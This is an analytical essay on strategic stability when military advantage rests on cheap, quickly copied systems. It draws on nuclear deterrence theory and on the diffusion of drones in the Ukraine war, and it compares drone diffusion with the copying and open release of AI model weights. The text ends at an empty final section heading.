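# Strategic stability when AI advantage rests on cheap, quickly copied mass

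## What do strategic stability, cheap mass and a technological lead mean?

Strategic stability is a condition in which fear of the consequences keeps rivals from attacking each other, and neither has much reason to strike first or race to build more weapons. The idea dates from the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union. Analysts now also apply it to newer technologies, including drones and artificial intelligence (AI). For decades the United States held its military lead through a fairly small number of costly machines that almost nobody else could build. A state can now also hold a lead through large numbers of cheap systems, such as hundreds of thousands of drones or many copies of one AI model running at once. Whether this kind of lead shrinks faster, and whether that makes war more likely, depends on the meaning of "stability", "cheap" and "lead", which people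 use loosely.

### Stability and the first blow

Strategists borrowed the word "stability" from physics, where a stable equilibrium recovers from a disturbance and an unstable one collapses. In the foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), the economist Thomas Schelling recalled how long it took to see what stability required of nuclear forces. A US panel called the Gaither Committee first spelled out in 1957, twelve years into the nuclear age, that a threat to retaliate depends on a force that can survive an attack meant to destroy it. The American force at the time was not assured of surviving such an attack.

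*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) responds to a journalist's argument that a Soviet attack would be folly even if the Soviets had ten thousand missiles and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers, because ten bombs are terrible enough. Wohlstetter answered that the bombs would almost certainly never arrive. Even if the bombers were dispersed and heavily sheltered, he put each one's chance of surviving the attack on it at about one in a million. Deterrence depends on what theorists call a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. Such a force must meet six requirements: run affordably and safely in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy its target.

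If neither side has a secure second-strike force, each could disarm the other by striking first, and each knows that the other could do the same. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examined whether such fears could multiply each other even between two rational players who understood their predicament. Secure second-strike forces on both sides remove the reason for the fear, because neither side expects to lose its weapons by waiting. That is why Robert McNamara, then US defense secretary, could tell the Senate that he was pleased to see the Soviets building invulnerable retaliatory forces.

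This way of thinking upset the older assumption that fewer weapons are always safer. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, considered a treaty limit on missiles. To illustrate, suppose a state needs 100 missiles left after an attack, and each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the state has 200 missiles, the attacker must fire 200, one at each, to cut the expected survivors to 100. If it has 400, the attacker must fire two at each, or 800. If it has 800, the attacker must fire three at each, or 2,400. The number of missiles the attacker needs grows faster than the defender's force, so a low cap on both sides can leave them more exposed to a first strike than a high one. Larger numbers can therefore make a rivalry more stable. A weapon's effect on stability depends on whether it is more useful for starting a war or for answering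 an attack. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 essay, warned that judging this takes careful analysis, which quickly goes out of date. For example, a satellite that gives warning of an attack may, a year later, help an attacker find targets.

### Two parts and two directions

The usual definition of strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to strike first once a confrontation has begun. Arms-race stability is the absence of pressure to build up forces quickly in peacetime. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, regards them as one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears for its nuclear forces can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours or days, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over years. Acton's example of the slower responses is Soviet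 leader Nikita Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba, which seems to have been partly a reaction to learning in early 1962 that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike. Cheap weapons may make the timescales overlap even more, since a state whose factories can add thousands of drones in a few months can build up its forces during a crisis.

Acton would use the term "strategic stability" only for nuclear fears. Applying it to drones and software stretches its meaning, but Gavin (2026) notes in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that no clear definition has ever emerged. Gavin's more serious objection is to the history behind the concept. Schelling and his colleagues feared accidental war, surprise attack and arms races, and they read those fears into 1914 and Pearl Harbor. Most historians now see the First World War as the result of deliberate political choices,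 and Washington had known for months that its demands on Japan made war very likely. The most intense arms race of the mid-nineteenth century, between the British and French navies, did not lead to war.

Acton had already answered much of this. He wrote that defenders of the concept claimed only that nobody should feel pushed into shooting first once relations have broken down for some other reason, not that weapons cause wars by themselves. That modest version seems consistent with Gavin's history, but it limits what any argument about drones or AI can establish. A technology can add to the pressure on leaders in a crisis, but whether there is a crisis depends mostly on politics.

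Gavin also urges strategists to consider stability both vertically, between the great powers, and horizontally, as technology spreads to other states and to armed groups. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026), the introduction to the same *Texas National Security Review* roundtable, takes up the distinction. What helps stability in one direction can harm it in the other. During the Cold War, Washington could have accepted full mutual vulnerability with Moscow, which would have suited the vertical relationship. But West Germany would then have had good reason to doubt that the United States would risk its own cities for German ones, and might have built a bomb. To prevent that, the United States kept seeking a nuclear advantage, even though the theory of stability implied that it should stop.

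Cheap weapons could produce the same kind of conflict. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that Ukraine's drones and missiles have let a state without nuclear weapons inflict heavy losses on one that has them. They think this may make future aggressors hesitate and weaken the desire to acquire nuclear weapons. But if a mid-sized country can build such weapons in wartime, many other buyers can get them too, including dangerous ones.

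### From attritable to exquisite

Defence writers call a system exquisite if it is very capable, costly, few in number and slow to replace. They call a system attritable if it is cheap enough to lose and replace. In *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, Horowitz and Kahn (2026) treat the two terms as ends of a scale, and place a system on it by its unit cost, how easily its owner can replace it, and how many are needed to have an effect.

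Small first-person-view drones are at the attritable end. A pilot steers each one using the picture from its camera, often straight into a nearby target, and units that use these drones expect to lose them. The Shahed-136, an Iranian one-way attack drone, is a little further along. It does roughly the work of a cruise missile, flies up to 2,000 kilometres, and costs between $20,000 and $50,000. Large surveillance drones such as the Turkish TB2 are somewhere in the middle. They can cost millions of dollars, excluding operating costs. Losing one matters less than losing a fighter jet, but Horowitz and Kahn say they are not disposable.

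Stealth aircraft such as the F-35 are at the exquisite end. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, groups the F-35 with aircraft carriers and Virginia-class submarines as the kind of system that has taken up most of the US defence budget for forty years. A military expects to keep such machines for decades, so they have to work, but it can tolerate some failures in developing a cheap drone because it expects to replace the drone soon anyway. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes the same contrast in Replicator, a Pentagon programme for fielding thousands of low-cost autonomous systems. The programme's drones are meant to enter service quickly and be replaced by newer designs much sooner than a carrier would be.

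The term "attritable" has no settled definition. A House subcommittee found the Pentagon's use of it ambiguous and asked for a definition (DiNardo, 2024, *DOD tasked with defining use of 'attritable UAS'*). One proposal in the Small Wars Journal (2026) would cover systems designed to return from a mission when possible. Read strictly, that excludes the Shahed, which never returns. A broader sense that includes the Shahed is more useful here, but what counts as attritable depends on the owner's budget, since a drone that the US Air Force can easily afford to lose may be the most expensive thing a militia owns.

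### Precise mass

For most of the last century a military had to choose between accuracy and numbers. In the Second World War fewer than 20 percent of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of their targets, so air forces sent many bombers. Guided weapons later let one aircraft do what had taken a fleet, but they were expensive, and the United States decided to buy fewer, better weapons. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024), in *Stealth and Scale*, argue that the choice between accuracy and numbers has largely disappeared. Precision guidance is about fifty years old and the know-how has spread. Commercial factories make suitable parts, commercial satellites are open to paying customers, and software does more of the flying. Horowitz calls the result "precise mass", meaning large numbers of cheap, accurate, increasingly autonomous weapons and sensors. Horowitz and Schwartz say Ukraine, whose economy ranks 57th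 in the world, can make four million drones a year; the United States, by comparison, has fewer than five thousand military aircraft.

Those two figures measure different things, and a quadcopter cannot replace a bomber. Horowitz and Schwartz claim only that a military, even a weak one, can now have precision and numbers in the same weapon. Horowitz grants that a cheap one-way drone is not as good as a Tomahawk cruise missile. He and Schwartz also do not say that quality has stopped mattering. They expect submarines and stealthy aircraft to survive because even ten thousand accurate weapons are no use against a target the enemy cannot find.

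### The software counterpart

AI models have a different cost structure from both drones and stealth aircraft. Suppose a system costs *F* to develop and *c* for each unit, so that the average cost of *n* units is *F*/*n* + *c*. For a stealth aircraft, both *F* and *c* are enormous. For a one-way drone, both are modest, and the owner pays *c* again for every flight. For a leading AI model, *F* is very large because it covers huge numbers of specialised chips running for weeks or months, the researchers, and the failed experiments. But *c* is close to zero, because training produces a file, a long list of numbers called parameters or weights, which costs almost nothing to copy.

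Unlike making copies, running them takes chips and electricity in proportion to their number, so a thousand copies working for an hour cost roughly a thousand times as much as one. A state with a superb model but few chips can therefore run only a few copies at once. If a copy is shut down, though, the owner can start another from the same file. This makes each copy attritable even though the model itself is exquisite, a combination with no obvious equivalent in hardware.

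Who holds the file therefore matters a great deal. Some developers keep it on their own servers and sell access. Others publish it as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *F* then drops to almost nothing for anyone who downloads it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Drones and AI models are both "cheap mass" because their owner can field them in large numbers, but they are separate cases. Horowitz points out that precise mass does not depend on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and that Ukraine launches precision weapons without them. The speed at which drones spread is weak evidence of how fast models will spread, unless someone can show that the same obstacles hold followers back in both cases.

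### What it means for a lead to erode

A technological lead can be measured as a capability gap, which is how much better the leader is at one moment, or as a lag, which is how long a follower takes to reach a level the leader has already reached. Neither measure is enough to predict how long the leader will stay ahead, because the leader may keep improving. Suppose a rival copies every new design in six months. A leader that introduces a better design every four months is always one or two designs ahead, for as long as it can keep up the pace. If it introduces only one a year, the rival matches it for half of every year. The lag is six months in both cases, but only the faster innovator has a standing lead, meaning that it stays ahead through repeated innovation even though rivals soon copy each design.

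"Erosion" is also ambiguous, because a rival can wear down an advantage in three ways. It can copy the system, as American engineers did when they reverse-engineered the Shahed to make a drone called LUCAS. It can counter the system, by using jamming or cheap interceptors against drones, or by repairing the software flaws that an AI model would have exploited. Or it can match the leader's numbers, which takes factories for drones and chips for AI. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. The United States had used LUCAS in combat by March 2026, yet Horowitz and Kahn could not say how many it was able to produce. A copied weapon remains useful to both sides, while a good countermeasure lowers its value for everyone, including those who copied it.

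The question of whether a cheap advantage lasts therefore has two parts. Once a state has fielded a cheap system in numbers that matter, how long does a rival need to build the same system, to blunt it, or to field as many? And is each of those times shorter than it would be for an exquisite system?

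## Why might a cheap advantage be copied sooner than an expensive one?

The argument that cheap systems spread quickly has four premises: their makers buy parts from ordinary commercial suppliers, building one takes little secret knowledge, rivals can watch the system at work and collect the wreckage, and a failed attempt to copy one costs little. These premises hold up fairly well for small drones and seem wrong for stealth fighters. The broader conclusion that cheap leads are short and expensive leads are long is less certain, because two of the most expensive weapons of the twentieth century lost their lead within about five years, and at least one method of attack that costs almost nothing spread slowly.

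### Parts, know-how, wreckage and failed attempts

Commercial demand helps a technology spread. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gives the example of railways. The Prussian army was the first to work out how to move troops quickly by rail, but companies were laying dense networks around the world to carry goods, so no state could keep a lasting advantage. Stealth technology has no civilian customers, and very few states have managed to imitate it.

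*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that most weapons used to have more in common with civilian technology such as railways. In the First World War, carmakers used their existing factories to build aircraft and tanks, and Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting. Fighters and submarines are now too different from civilian products for manufacturers to switch to making them this way. Military jet engines require machine tools more precise than any commercial company needs, and three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can ruin a stealth aircraft's ability to hide from radar.

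Small drones look like a return to the older pattern. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and more than 500 were making 4.5 million first-person-view drones a year by 2025. But Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, warns that Ukraine's drone industry relies deeply on Chinese components and materials, and that China dominates the production of sensors, motors, battery cells and rare-earth elements. Commercial parts make copying fast for anyone the supplier is willing to serve, but in a war involving China, it might refuse to supply many states.

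A rival can find it harder to get the knowledge it needs to copy a weapon than to buy what it needs. Latecomers can skip the innovator's mistakes and save much of the cost of research, which is why theories of international politics have generally treated copying as easy. Gilli and Gilli think that this "advantage of backwardness" has shrunk as weapons have become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and every added part can interfere with others. Engineers find these faults by building, testing and reworking. Much of what they learn is therefore tacit, meaning that they know it from experience and cannot fully write it down. The knowledge is also spread across many people. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a defector could take only a fraction of it to a rival.

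A copier also needs the laboratories, test sites, skilled workers and past projects that let it use stolen information, which Gilli and Gilli together call absorptive capacity. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, then found that Soviet milling machines could not cut metal accurately enough. Even the original maker can lose the know-how. When the United States needed more of a warhead material codenamed Fogbank, few records survived and most of the experts had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

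A small drone is far easier to build. It has few parts, and since it may fly only once, it can be badly made and still be useful. An open-weight AI model is different because whoever downloads it gets a finished product but does not learn how to train a better one.

Wreckage is most useful to a rival that could already build something similar. China obtained an F-117, the first American stealth aircraft, after one crashed in Serbia in 1999. Chinese hackers later took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs for stealth fighters. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service eighteen years after the crash, and Gilli and Gilli report that features on its sides and rear made it much easier to detect. American engineers had no comparable trouble copying the Shahed drone. A competent workshop can reproduce almost everything in a captured one.

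The cost of failure differs just as much. China spent about $22 billion between 2010 and 2015 on an engine for its combat aircraft. The more advanced engines meant for the J-20 ran into serious problems, including an explosion in a ground test in 2015, and three years later engineers had reportedly still not found the main cause. A workshop that wrecks a small drone loses a few hundred dollars and can try again the same day. Hundreds of firms can try at once, and only one has to succeed for the country to have a copy. But cheap failure also helps the innovator, which can work on its next design just as cheaply.

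### What a low price leaves in place

All four premises are about making the weapon, but using it well is a separate problem. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), is built around this difference. It holds that a major military innovation spreads slowly if it needs a lot of money or a lot of organisational change. The money needed depends mainly on the unit price, and is lower where civilian industry already makes the technology. Organisational change means new doctrine, training and careers, and sometimes a new idea of what the force is for. Expensive innovations tend to reinforce the position of already powerful states, while innovations that demand a lot of reorganisation tend to give the first mover a longer lead.

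Horowitz tested the theory on four innovations. Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and reorganisation, and battleships required a moderate amount of each. Nuclear weapons required enormous sums but relatively little reorganisation. Suicide bombing, the most useful case for thinking about cheap weapons, required almost no money but a lot of reorganisation. Al-Qaeda adopted it, but the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which were older and had succeeded with other methods, never did, even though they could afford it. Horowitz argues that established groups have more layers of leaders who can block a change, and that the tactic kills members whose skills the group needs. Public opinion may also have held them back, which is consistent with the theory.

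The same barrier can hold back a rich organisation, as it did the Royal Navy with the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918 and could afford to build more. But it was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and it saw the carrier mainly as a base for planes that would spot targets for battleship guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could attack on its own.

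The theory's main weakness is that organisational capacity is hard to measure. A *Book Review* of Horowitz's work in the Yale Review of International Studies objects that the term is defined so loosely that one can decide a state had the capacity simply because it succeeded. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, Gilli and Gilli made a narrower complaint about Horowitz's use of a terrorist group's age to judge how rigid it is. They think size would be a better guide. These objections are good reasons to distrust precise forecasts from the theory, but they don't refute the simpler point that an army can own a weapon and be unable to use it properly.

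The low price of drones removes the financial barrier to copying them but not the organisational one. An army still has to train thousands of pilots, get new designs to its units in weeks, and treat heavy losses of equipment as normal. A Hoover Institution essay on mass in war argues that cheap weapons add to a force's strength only if it can deliver them fast and modify them as the enemy adapts, which requires a different way of buying from the one developed for costly platforms. Leading militaries may find this especially hard, and could need years to learn how to use a drone they had copied in months. Horowitz noted in 2018 that the US Air Force, where fighter pilots dominate, had been slow to invest in uncrewed aircraft.

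Horowitz thought the speed at which AI spreads would depend on the cost of the hardware for training it. If that hardware stayed too expensive for most countries, he expected AI to spread more slowly and the innovators to keep more of their advantage.

### The drone forecast of 2016

Gilli and Gilli had already applied their reasoning to drones in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) and concluded that poor countries and armed groups would gain little from the technology. In *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (2016), an excerpt from that article, they pointed out that one high-end American drone, such as the Reaper, needs 300 to 600 highly skilled people on the ground, satellites to carry its data, and a command network that can act on that data. They predicted that drone strikes would not proliferate.

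The drones that mattered after 2022 did not need most of this. The forecast went wrong in several specific places:

- **Range.** In The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016), Gilli and Gilli wrote that most countries could not operate drones much beyond 100 kilometres, because they had no communications satellites. The Shahed flies up to twenty times as far. It can follow a preset route to fixed coordinates, so nobody has to stay in contact with it.
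- **Producers.** The same article described Turkish and Iranian drones as not very reliable, and noted Iran's history of unveiling fake weapons. Turkey's TB2 went on to help Azerbaijan win a war in 2020, and Russia has fired thousands of Iranian-designed Shaheds at Ukraine.
- **Armed groups.** They thought mortars and car bombs were far better value for terrorists. A car bomb cannot hit a ship at sea. The Houthis in Yemen have used Shaheds and other cheap weapons against shipping in the Red Sea, at a cost to shipping companies and the US Navy that Horowitz and Schwartz put in the billions of dollars.
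- **Vulnerability.** They were right that simple countermeasures could bring drones down, and Ukraine was reportedly losing ten thousand a month by late 2024. They inferred that drones would have no sustained effect on stability. But Horowitz and Schwartz reckon that the Shahed is cheap enough to be worth firing even if only 10 or 20 percent get through.

The common mistake was to take the Reaper as the standard and treat anything simpler as unimportant. The forecast has done better for the Reaper itself and other drones of that class. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare*, Kreuzer reviewed his 2014 predictions ten years later and found that, as he had expected, the most advanced strategic drones had spread only a little, while small tactical ones had spread widely. He was assessing his own predictions, but the pattern fits both theories. Gilli and Gilli also later defined the limits of their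 argument more carefully. Their policy brief *Imitation, innovation, disruption* (2019) says that complexity is a problem especially for ships and aircraft that must operate against a capable opponent. An attritable drone avoids much of that complexity because its owner does not need it to survive.

### How long rivals took to match costly systems

If a high price protected a lead, the most expensive weapons should have stayed unmatched the longest. The evidence from three famous cases is mixed.

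| System | Entered service or first used | Nearest rival | Time to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMS *Dreadnought* | 1906 | Germany | Three to five years |
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | Soviet Union, first test in 1949 | Four years |
| F-22 stealth fighter | 2005 | China, J-20 in service in 2017 | More than 14 years: still inferior in 2019 |

HMS *Dreadnought*, a British battleship with the firepower of two or three of its predecessors, made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany was badly placed to respond. It had only a little over a decade of experience building modern warships, its navy had ignored intelligence about the British design, and Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme, had obstructed German research on turbines. German industry caught up anyway, partly because the steelmaker Krupp already made excellent armour and guns. At Jutland in 1916, the British and German fleets had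 similar hit rates, each a little over 2 percent of shells fired.

The Soviet Union matched the atomic bomb about as quickly, in four years, although the American project had cost some $2 billion at 1940s prices. Spies helped, and so did Stalin's willingness to spend whatever it took. Adoption-capacity theory fits this case reasonably well, since the main barrier was money, which a determined great power can find.

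Stealth took much longer to copy. China did not have a stealth fighter in service until 34 years after the F-117 became operational in 1983. Copying did not save much money either. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates of $100–120 million for a J-20 and about $143 million for an F-22, which they call a saving of 14 to 20 percent, though the figures imply 16 to 30. They also cite a 2017 US Air Force study on restarting F-22 production, six years after it stopped. The restart alone would have cost $10 billion, equal to a quarter of the estimated cost of buying another 194 aircraft.

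Gilli and Gilli attribute the contrast between the battleship and the fighter to growing complexity, which is probably a large part of the explanation. But the atomic bomb was also complex. Another difference is how good a copy has to be. Horowitz points out that even a rudimentary nuclear weapon gives its owner enormous power, whereas a second-rate stealth fighter may lose to a first-rate one. Cheap drones are more like the bomb in this respect, because a drone somewhat worse than the enemy's can still destroy a truck. Where a crude version is good enough, rivals can catch up sooner, whatever the original cost.

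Three cases chosen for their fame are a weak sample, and the table records only the quickest rival. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb four years after the United States, but eighty years later only nine states have one. How long a lead lasts can also change. Horowitz and Schwartz write that long-range precision strike remained close to an American monopoly for decades because a rival needed sensors, aircraft and guided munitions all at once, most of them expensive, and highly trained people to make them work together. The spread of precise mass has since ended that near-monopoly.

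### Lag, gap and standing lead

All these copying times concern a single innovation. How far ahead the innovator is at any moment also depends on how fast it is improving. Suppose its capability grows at a continuous rate *g*, so that after *t* years it has reached *C*e^(*gt*), where *C* is its starting level. A follower that trails by *L* years has what the leader had *L* years ago, which is *C*e^(*g*(*t* − *L*)). Dividing one by the other gives the capability gap as a ratio:

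leader ÷ follower = e^(*gL*)

If a technology improves by 5 percent a year and the leader is ten years ahead, the product *gL* is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is e^0.5, or about 1.65. If a technology improves at a continuous rate of 150 percent a year, which multiplies capability about four and a half times annually, a leader only four months ahead has the same ratio, because 1.5 × ⅓ is also 0.5. Both leaders are 65 percent better than their followers, although one lag is thirty times as long as the other. If the pace of the faster technology doubled and the lag stayed at four months, the ratio would rise to about 2.7.

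The numbers are invented for illustration. The formula assumes that growth and lag are constant, and that capability is a single quantity that can be meaningfully expressed as a ratio. Real progress comes in jumps, and a stolen design or a cut-off supply of parts can change the lag suddenly. A ratio of 1.65 also has no fixed military meaning, since it might decide one battle and make no difference to another.

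Even so, a standing lead can be fragile, as the example shows. In the fast technology, rivals match every new product within four months, and the leader stays 65 percent ahead only as long as it keeps innovating. If the leaders in both technologies stop improving for two months while their followers continue, the lead in the slow technology slips from 1.65 to about 1.64, and the lead in the fast one drops to 1.28. After four months, the fast technology's leader has no advantage left, while the slow technology's leader is still more than nine and a half years ahead. A strike, a budget dispute or a bad design decision that would hardly matter to a maker of stealth aircraft could erase a drone or AI producer's whole lead.

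Britain had to work to keep its naval lead after 1906. The *Dreadnought* had wiped out much of the value of older battleships, and Britain owned far more of those than Germany did, so its own innovation helped Germany gain ground. By 1909, according to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy*, the First Lord of the Admiralty was warning that Britain must launch eight more dreadnoughts within three years, or its lead in modern battleships would shrink to 16 against Germany's 13 by 1911. A leader in drones or AI has the same problem more often, because each new generation makes the leader's own stock obsolete along with everyone else's.

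Gilli and Gilli ask why, if imitation were easy, any state would innovate when it could wait and copy. One reason is to stay ahead, since a state that only copies is always one step behind. But a lead in cheap weapons can be expensive to maintain, because the leader has to pay for every new design, including the ones that fail, while the follower pays only to copy those that work.

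## How fast have cheap drones been copied and countered?

In the war in Ukraine, an army has usually needed six months to a year to copy a new kind of cheap drone in quantity. Finding a countermeasure has sometimes taken a few months, but in one important case neither side had a good one after eighteen months. Only some steps in the cycle take the "weeks" that commentators often cite for the whole. The evidence is unusually good for a war still under way, because Russia and Ukraine have fought with similar weapons since 2022 and analysts can examine the wreckage. But many of the figures come from one of the combatants.

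### The Shahed in three armies

Bondar and Errera's *From Shahed to Geran*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces the Shahed family back to 2019, when Houthi forces first used it against Saudi Arabia. Chapple's *Return To Sender?* dates the Shahed-136 itself to 2021. Russia received its first shipment in mid-August 2022, and Ukrainian forces recovered the first documented wreck on 13 September. About two months later, a Russian delegation travelled to Iran to complete a $1.75 billion deal to make the drone in Russia, where it is called the Geran-2.

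The first Russian plant began by assembling Iranian parts. By mid-2023 Russia was replacing Iranian navigation equipment with its own, and that year a second plant started making a version with Chinese engines and Russian electronics. The engine was easy to replace because the Iranian one was a copy of a German design that Chinese firms had also copied. Russia went from buying a finished weapon to making a modified one in roughly a year. It had a licence, a supply of parts and the inventor's help, all of which a hostile rival would lack, so this case shows only how fast a willing seller can pass on a cheap weapon.

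The United States copied its LUCAS drone from a captured Iranian Shahed. Horowitz, who promoted the project while at the Pentagon, told Altman (2026) in an interview for *How America's Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Suddenly Became An "Indispensable" Weapon* that the United States first obtained a Shahed from Ukraine in early 2024 and that the proposal for an American version reached his office that May. Bloomberg Government's *US Deploys Cheap Attack Drone Copied From Iranian Technology* (2025) reported on 3 December that US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, had set up a squadron of the copies. American forces first used them in combat in the opening attacks on Iran in 2026. The admiral in charge openly acknowledged the drone's Iranian origin, according to Sandboxx's *US embraces shanzhai with copycat Iranian drone*.

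Horowitz and Kahn say that LUCAS took eighteen months, which fits the period from the proposal in May 2024 to the squadron in late 2025. But the first wreck of the Iranian drone it copies had fallen in Ukraine 39 months before the squadron existed, and Iran had had the drone for about four years. For more than half of those 39 months, the United States had no programme to copy it. Horowitz recalls no real opposition, and the programme needed only tens of millions of dollars. But nobody had planned to spend the money, and the armed services were used to buying small numbers of the best available system. The delay therefore came mainly from deciding that a second-best weapon was worth having, rather than from the engineering. The United States also had only one squadron at a time when Russia was launching thousands of drones.

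China showed its own version of the Shahed at an air show in 2024, though a display does not prove that its forces use it. Horowitz and Kahn report that some observers believe Iran has benefited from Russia's experience and may have adopted changes that make the drone harder to jam. Bondar and Errera think Russia has mastered the Shahed more thoroughly than Iran, which designed it.

### From radio control to fibre-optic cable

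The contest over small drones at the front began with first-person-view drones that pilots steered by radio. *The Kyiv Independent* reports that Ukraine often introduced something that worked, such as the early use of these drones, and Russia then copied it and increased production. CNAS, an American think tank, also found that Russian forces quickly followed Ukraine in adopting commercial and home-made attack drones. Ukraine, however, could not fully match Russia's purpose-built military drones, which needed technology that commercial suppliers did not sell. That difference supports the idea that commercial parts speed up copying. Neither source gives the month Russia caught up, so the length of this first lag is unknown.

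The main defence was jamming, which drowns out the radio signal between pilot and drone. Both armies invested heavily in it during 2024, and drone makers responded by changing frequencies. Molloy interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and engineers, for her Australian Army study, *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*. She reports that drones mostly used two frequency bands in 2023 but a far wider range by 2025, so defenders needed many more jammers and still could not cover the whole front. Jamming was still useful, as were radio-controlled drones.

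A more radical answer was to do without radio. A fibre-optic drone trails a cable thinner than fishing line, which carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no signal to jam. Russia had these drones first. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia's fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025) and Sutea's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (2026) both date the first large-scale use to August 2024, in Russia's Kursk region, where Ukraine had seized territory. CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields* dates the first use of any kind to the spring of 2024. The dates are compatible if Russia spent a few months on small trials.

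Ukraine's response is harder to date, because "having" a drone can mean a workshop model or a weapon that most units know how to use. One team in a leading Ukrainian drone regiment received its first fibre-optic drones towards the end of the following winter. In March 2025 Kyrylo Veres, who commanded another such regiment, estimated that about one in ten Ukrainian drone units was using them effectively. Sutea writes that Ukrainian production was surging by mid-2025, that officials approved more than 80 designs within months, and that by February 2026 Ukraine was ahead in some respects, including range. Two days after Sutea's article appeared, Roche's *A Revolution in Drone Warfare* (2026) still described Ukraine as scrambling to catch up. Both accounts could be right, because approving a design does not equip brigades with it. The lag was about six months for the best units and probably a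 year or more for ordinary ones.

The delay had little to do with price or secrecy, since the new drone was a modification of one that Ukraine already made by the million, with cable that came mostly from China. According to CEPA, Kyiv did not at first think it needed the new drones. Even after it changed its mind, units had to train pilots, compare suppliers and work out a routine. Adoption-capacity theory would predict this delay for a cheap weapon that requires new habits. More surprisingly, the first model used at scale on the Russian side came from a volunteer technology project founded by a political scientist. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* argues that Russia's large state companies adapt too slowly to match Ukraine's hundreds of private firms. That may be true of the companies, but the argument underrates volunteer projects like this one.

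Russia's lead lasted long enough to help it force Ukraine out of Kursk. Ukraine supplied its troops there by a single route, which the new drones made extremely dangerous. Sutea reports that Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles there than Russia did over seven months, a ratio he calls unprecedented. Ukraine withdrew in March 2025, when few of its units had mastered the technology. The drones were only one cause of the withdrawal, since Russia also had North Korean troops and large numbers of guided bombs in Kursk. Still, a follower that needs a year to catch up can lose a seven-month campaign before it does.

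Data that do not depend on either army's claims suggest that strikes began to reach further. Durfee, in *ON 'FIRMS' Ground*, compared satellite records of war-related fires with maps of the front line for May to September in 2024 and 2025. The median distance of a fire from the front rose from 12.3 to 19 kilometres. The data include fires caused by artillery and missiles, and Durfee says that they do not prove that fibre-optic drones were responsible.

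Fibre-optic drones have been harder to counter than to copy. Soldiers hang nets over roads, shoot at the drones with shotguns, and try to detect them earlier by sound or radar. Sutea found no reliable defence in February 2026, eighteen months after Kursk. By then the drones were reportedly reaching other wars. That April, RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) described Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, adopting them.

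The other answer to jamming is to let software guide the drone if the link fails. Both sides were working on this before the fibre-optic drone appeared. Russian engineers turned to cable partly because automatic targeting was often less reliable than a good pilot and needed more expensive hardware. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, by Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, describes a Ukrainian system that can continue to a target a human has already chosen. No firm date exists for when either side had such guidance in quantity.

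### Interceptors and jet drones

Ukraine's best new defence against the Shahed was another cheap drone, the interceptor, which attacks drones in the air at a small fraction of the cost of an air-defence missile. Just Security reports that interceptor drones made 70 percent of the Shahed interceptions in the Kyiv region in February 2026.

Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones. An Iranian jet-powered Shahed had appeared over Ukraine as early as January 2024, and about a year later Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia was setting up its own production. The first Russian version used the old airframe, which was too weak for the higher speed. Russia introduced redesigned models in 2026 and stopped making the earlier one. Russia therefore took more than two years after the first jet drone appeared over Ukraine to build a large force of them.

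Muchitsch (2026), in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*, cites Ukrainian military figures showing that Ukraine stopped only 50 to 60 percent of the jet drones in the summer of 2026. The rate rose to 66 percent in October and 77.4 percent in the week of 22 to 28 November, when 255 of 1,126 got through. Ukraine had roughly halved the share it missed in about five months. But it stopped 91 percent of the slower drones, so a jet was still about two and a half times as likely to get through. These figures come from one combatant, and Muchitsch notes that rates fluctuate from attack to attack.

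### How long is a cycle?

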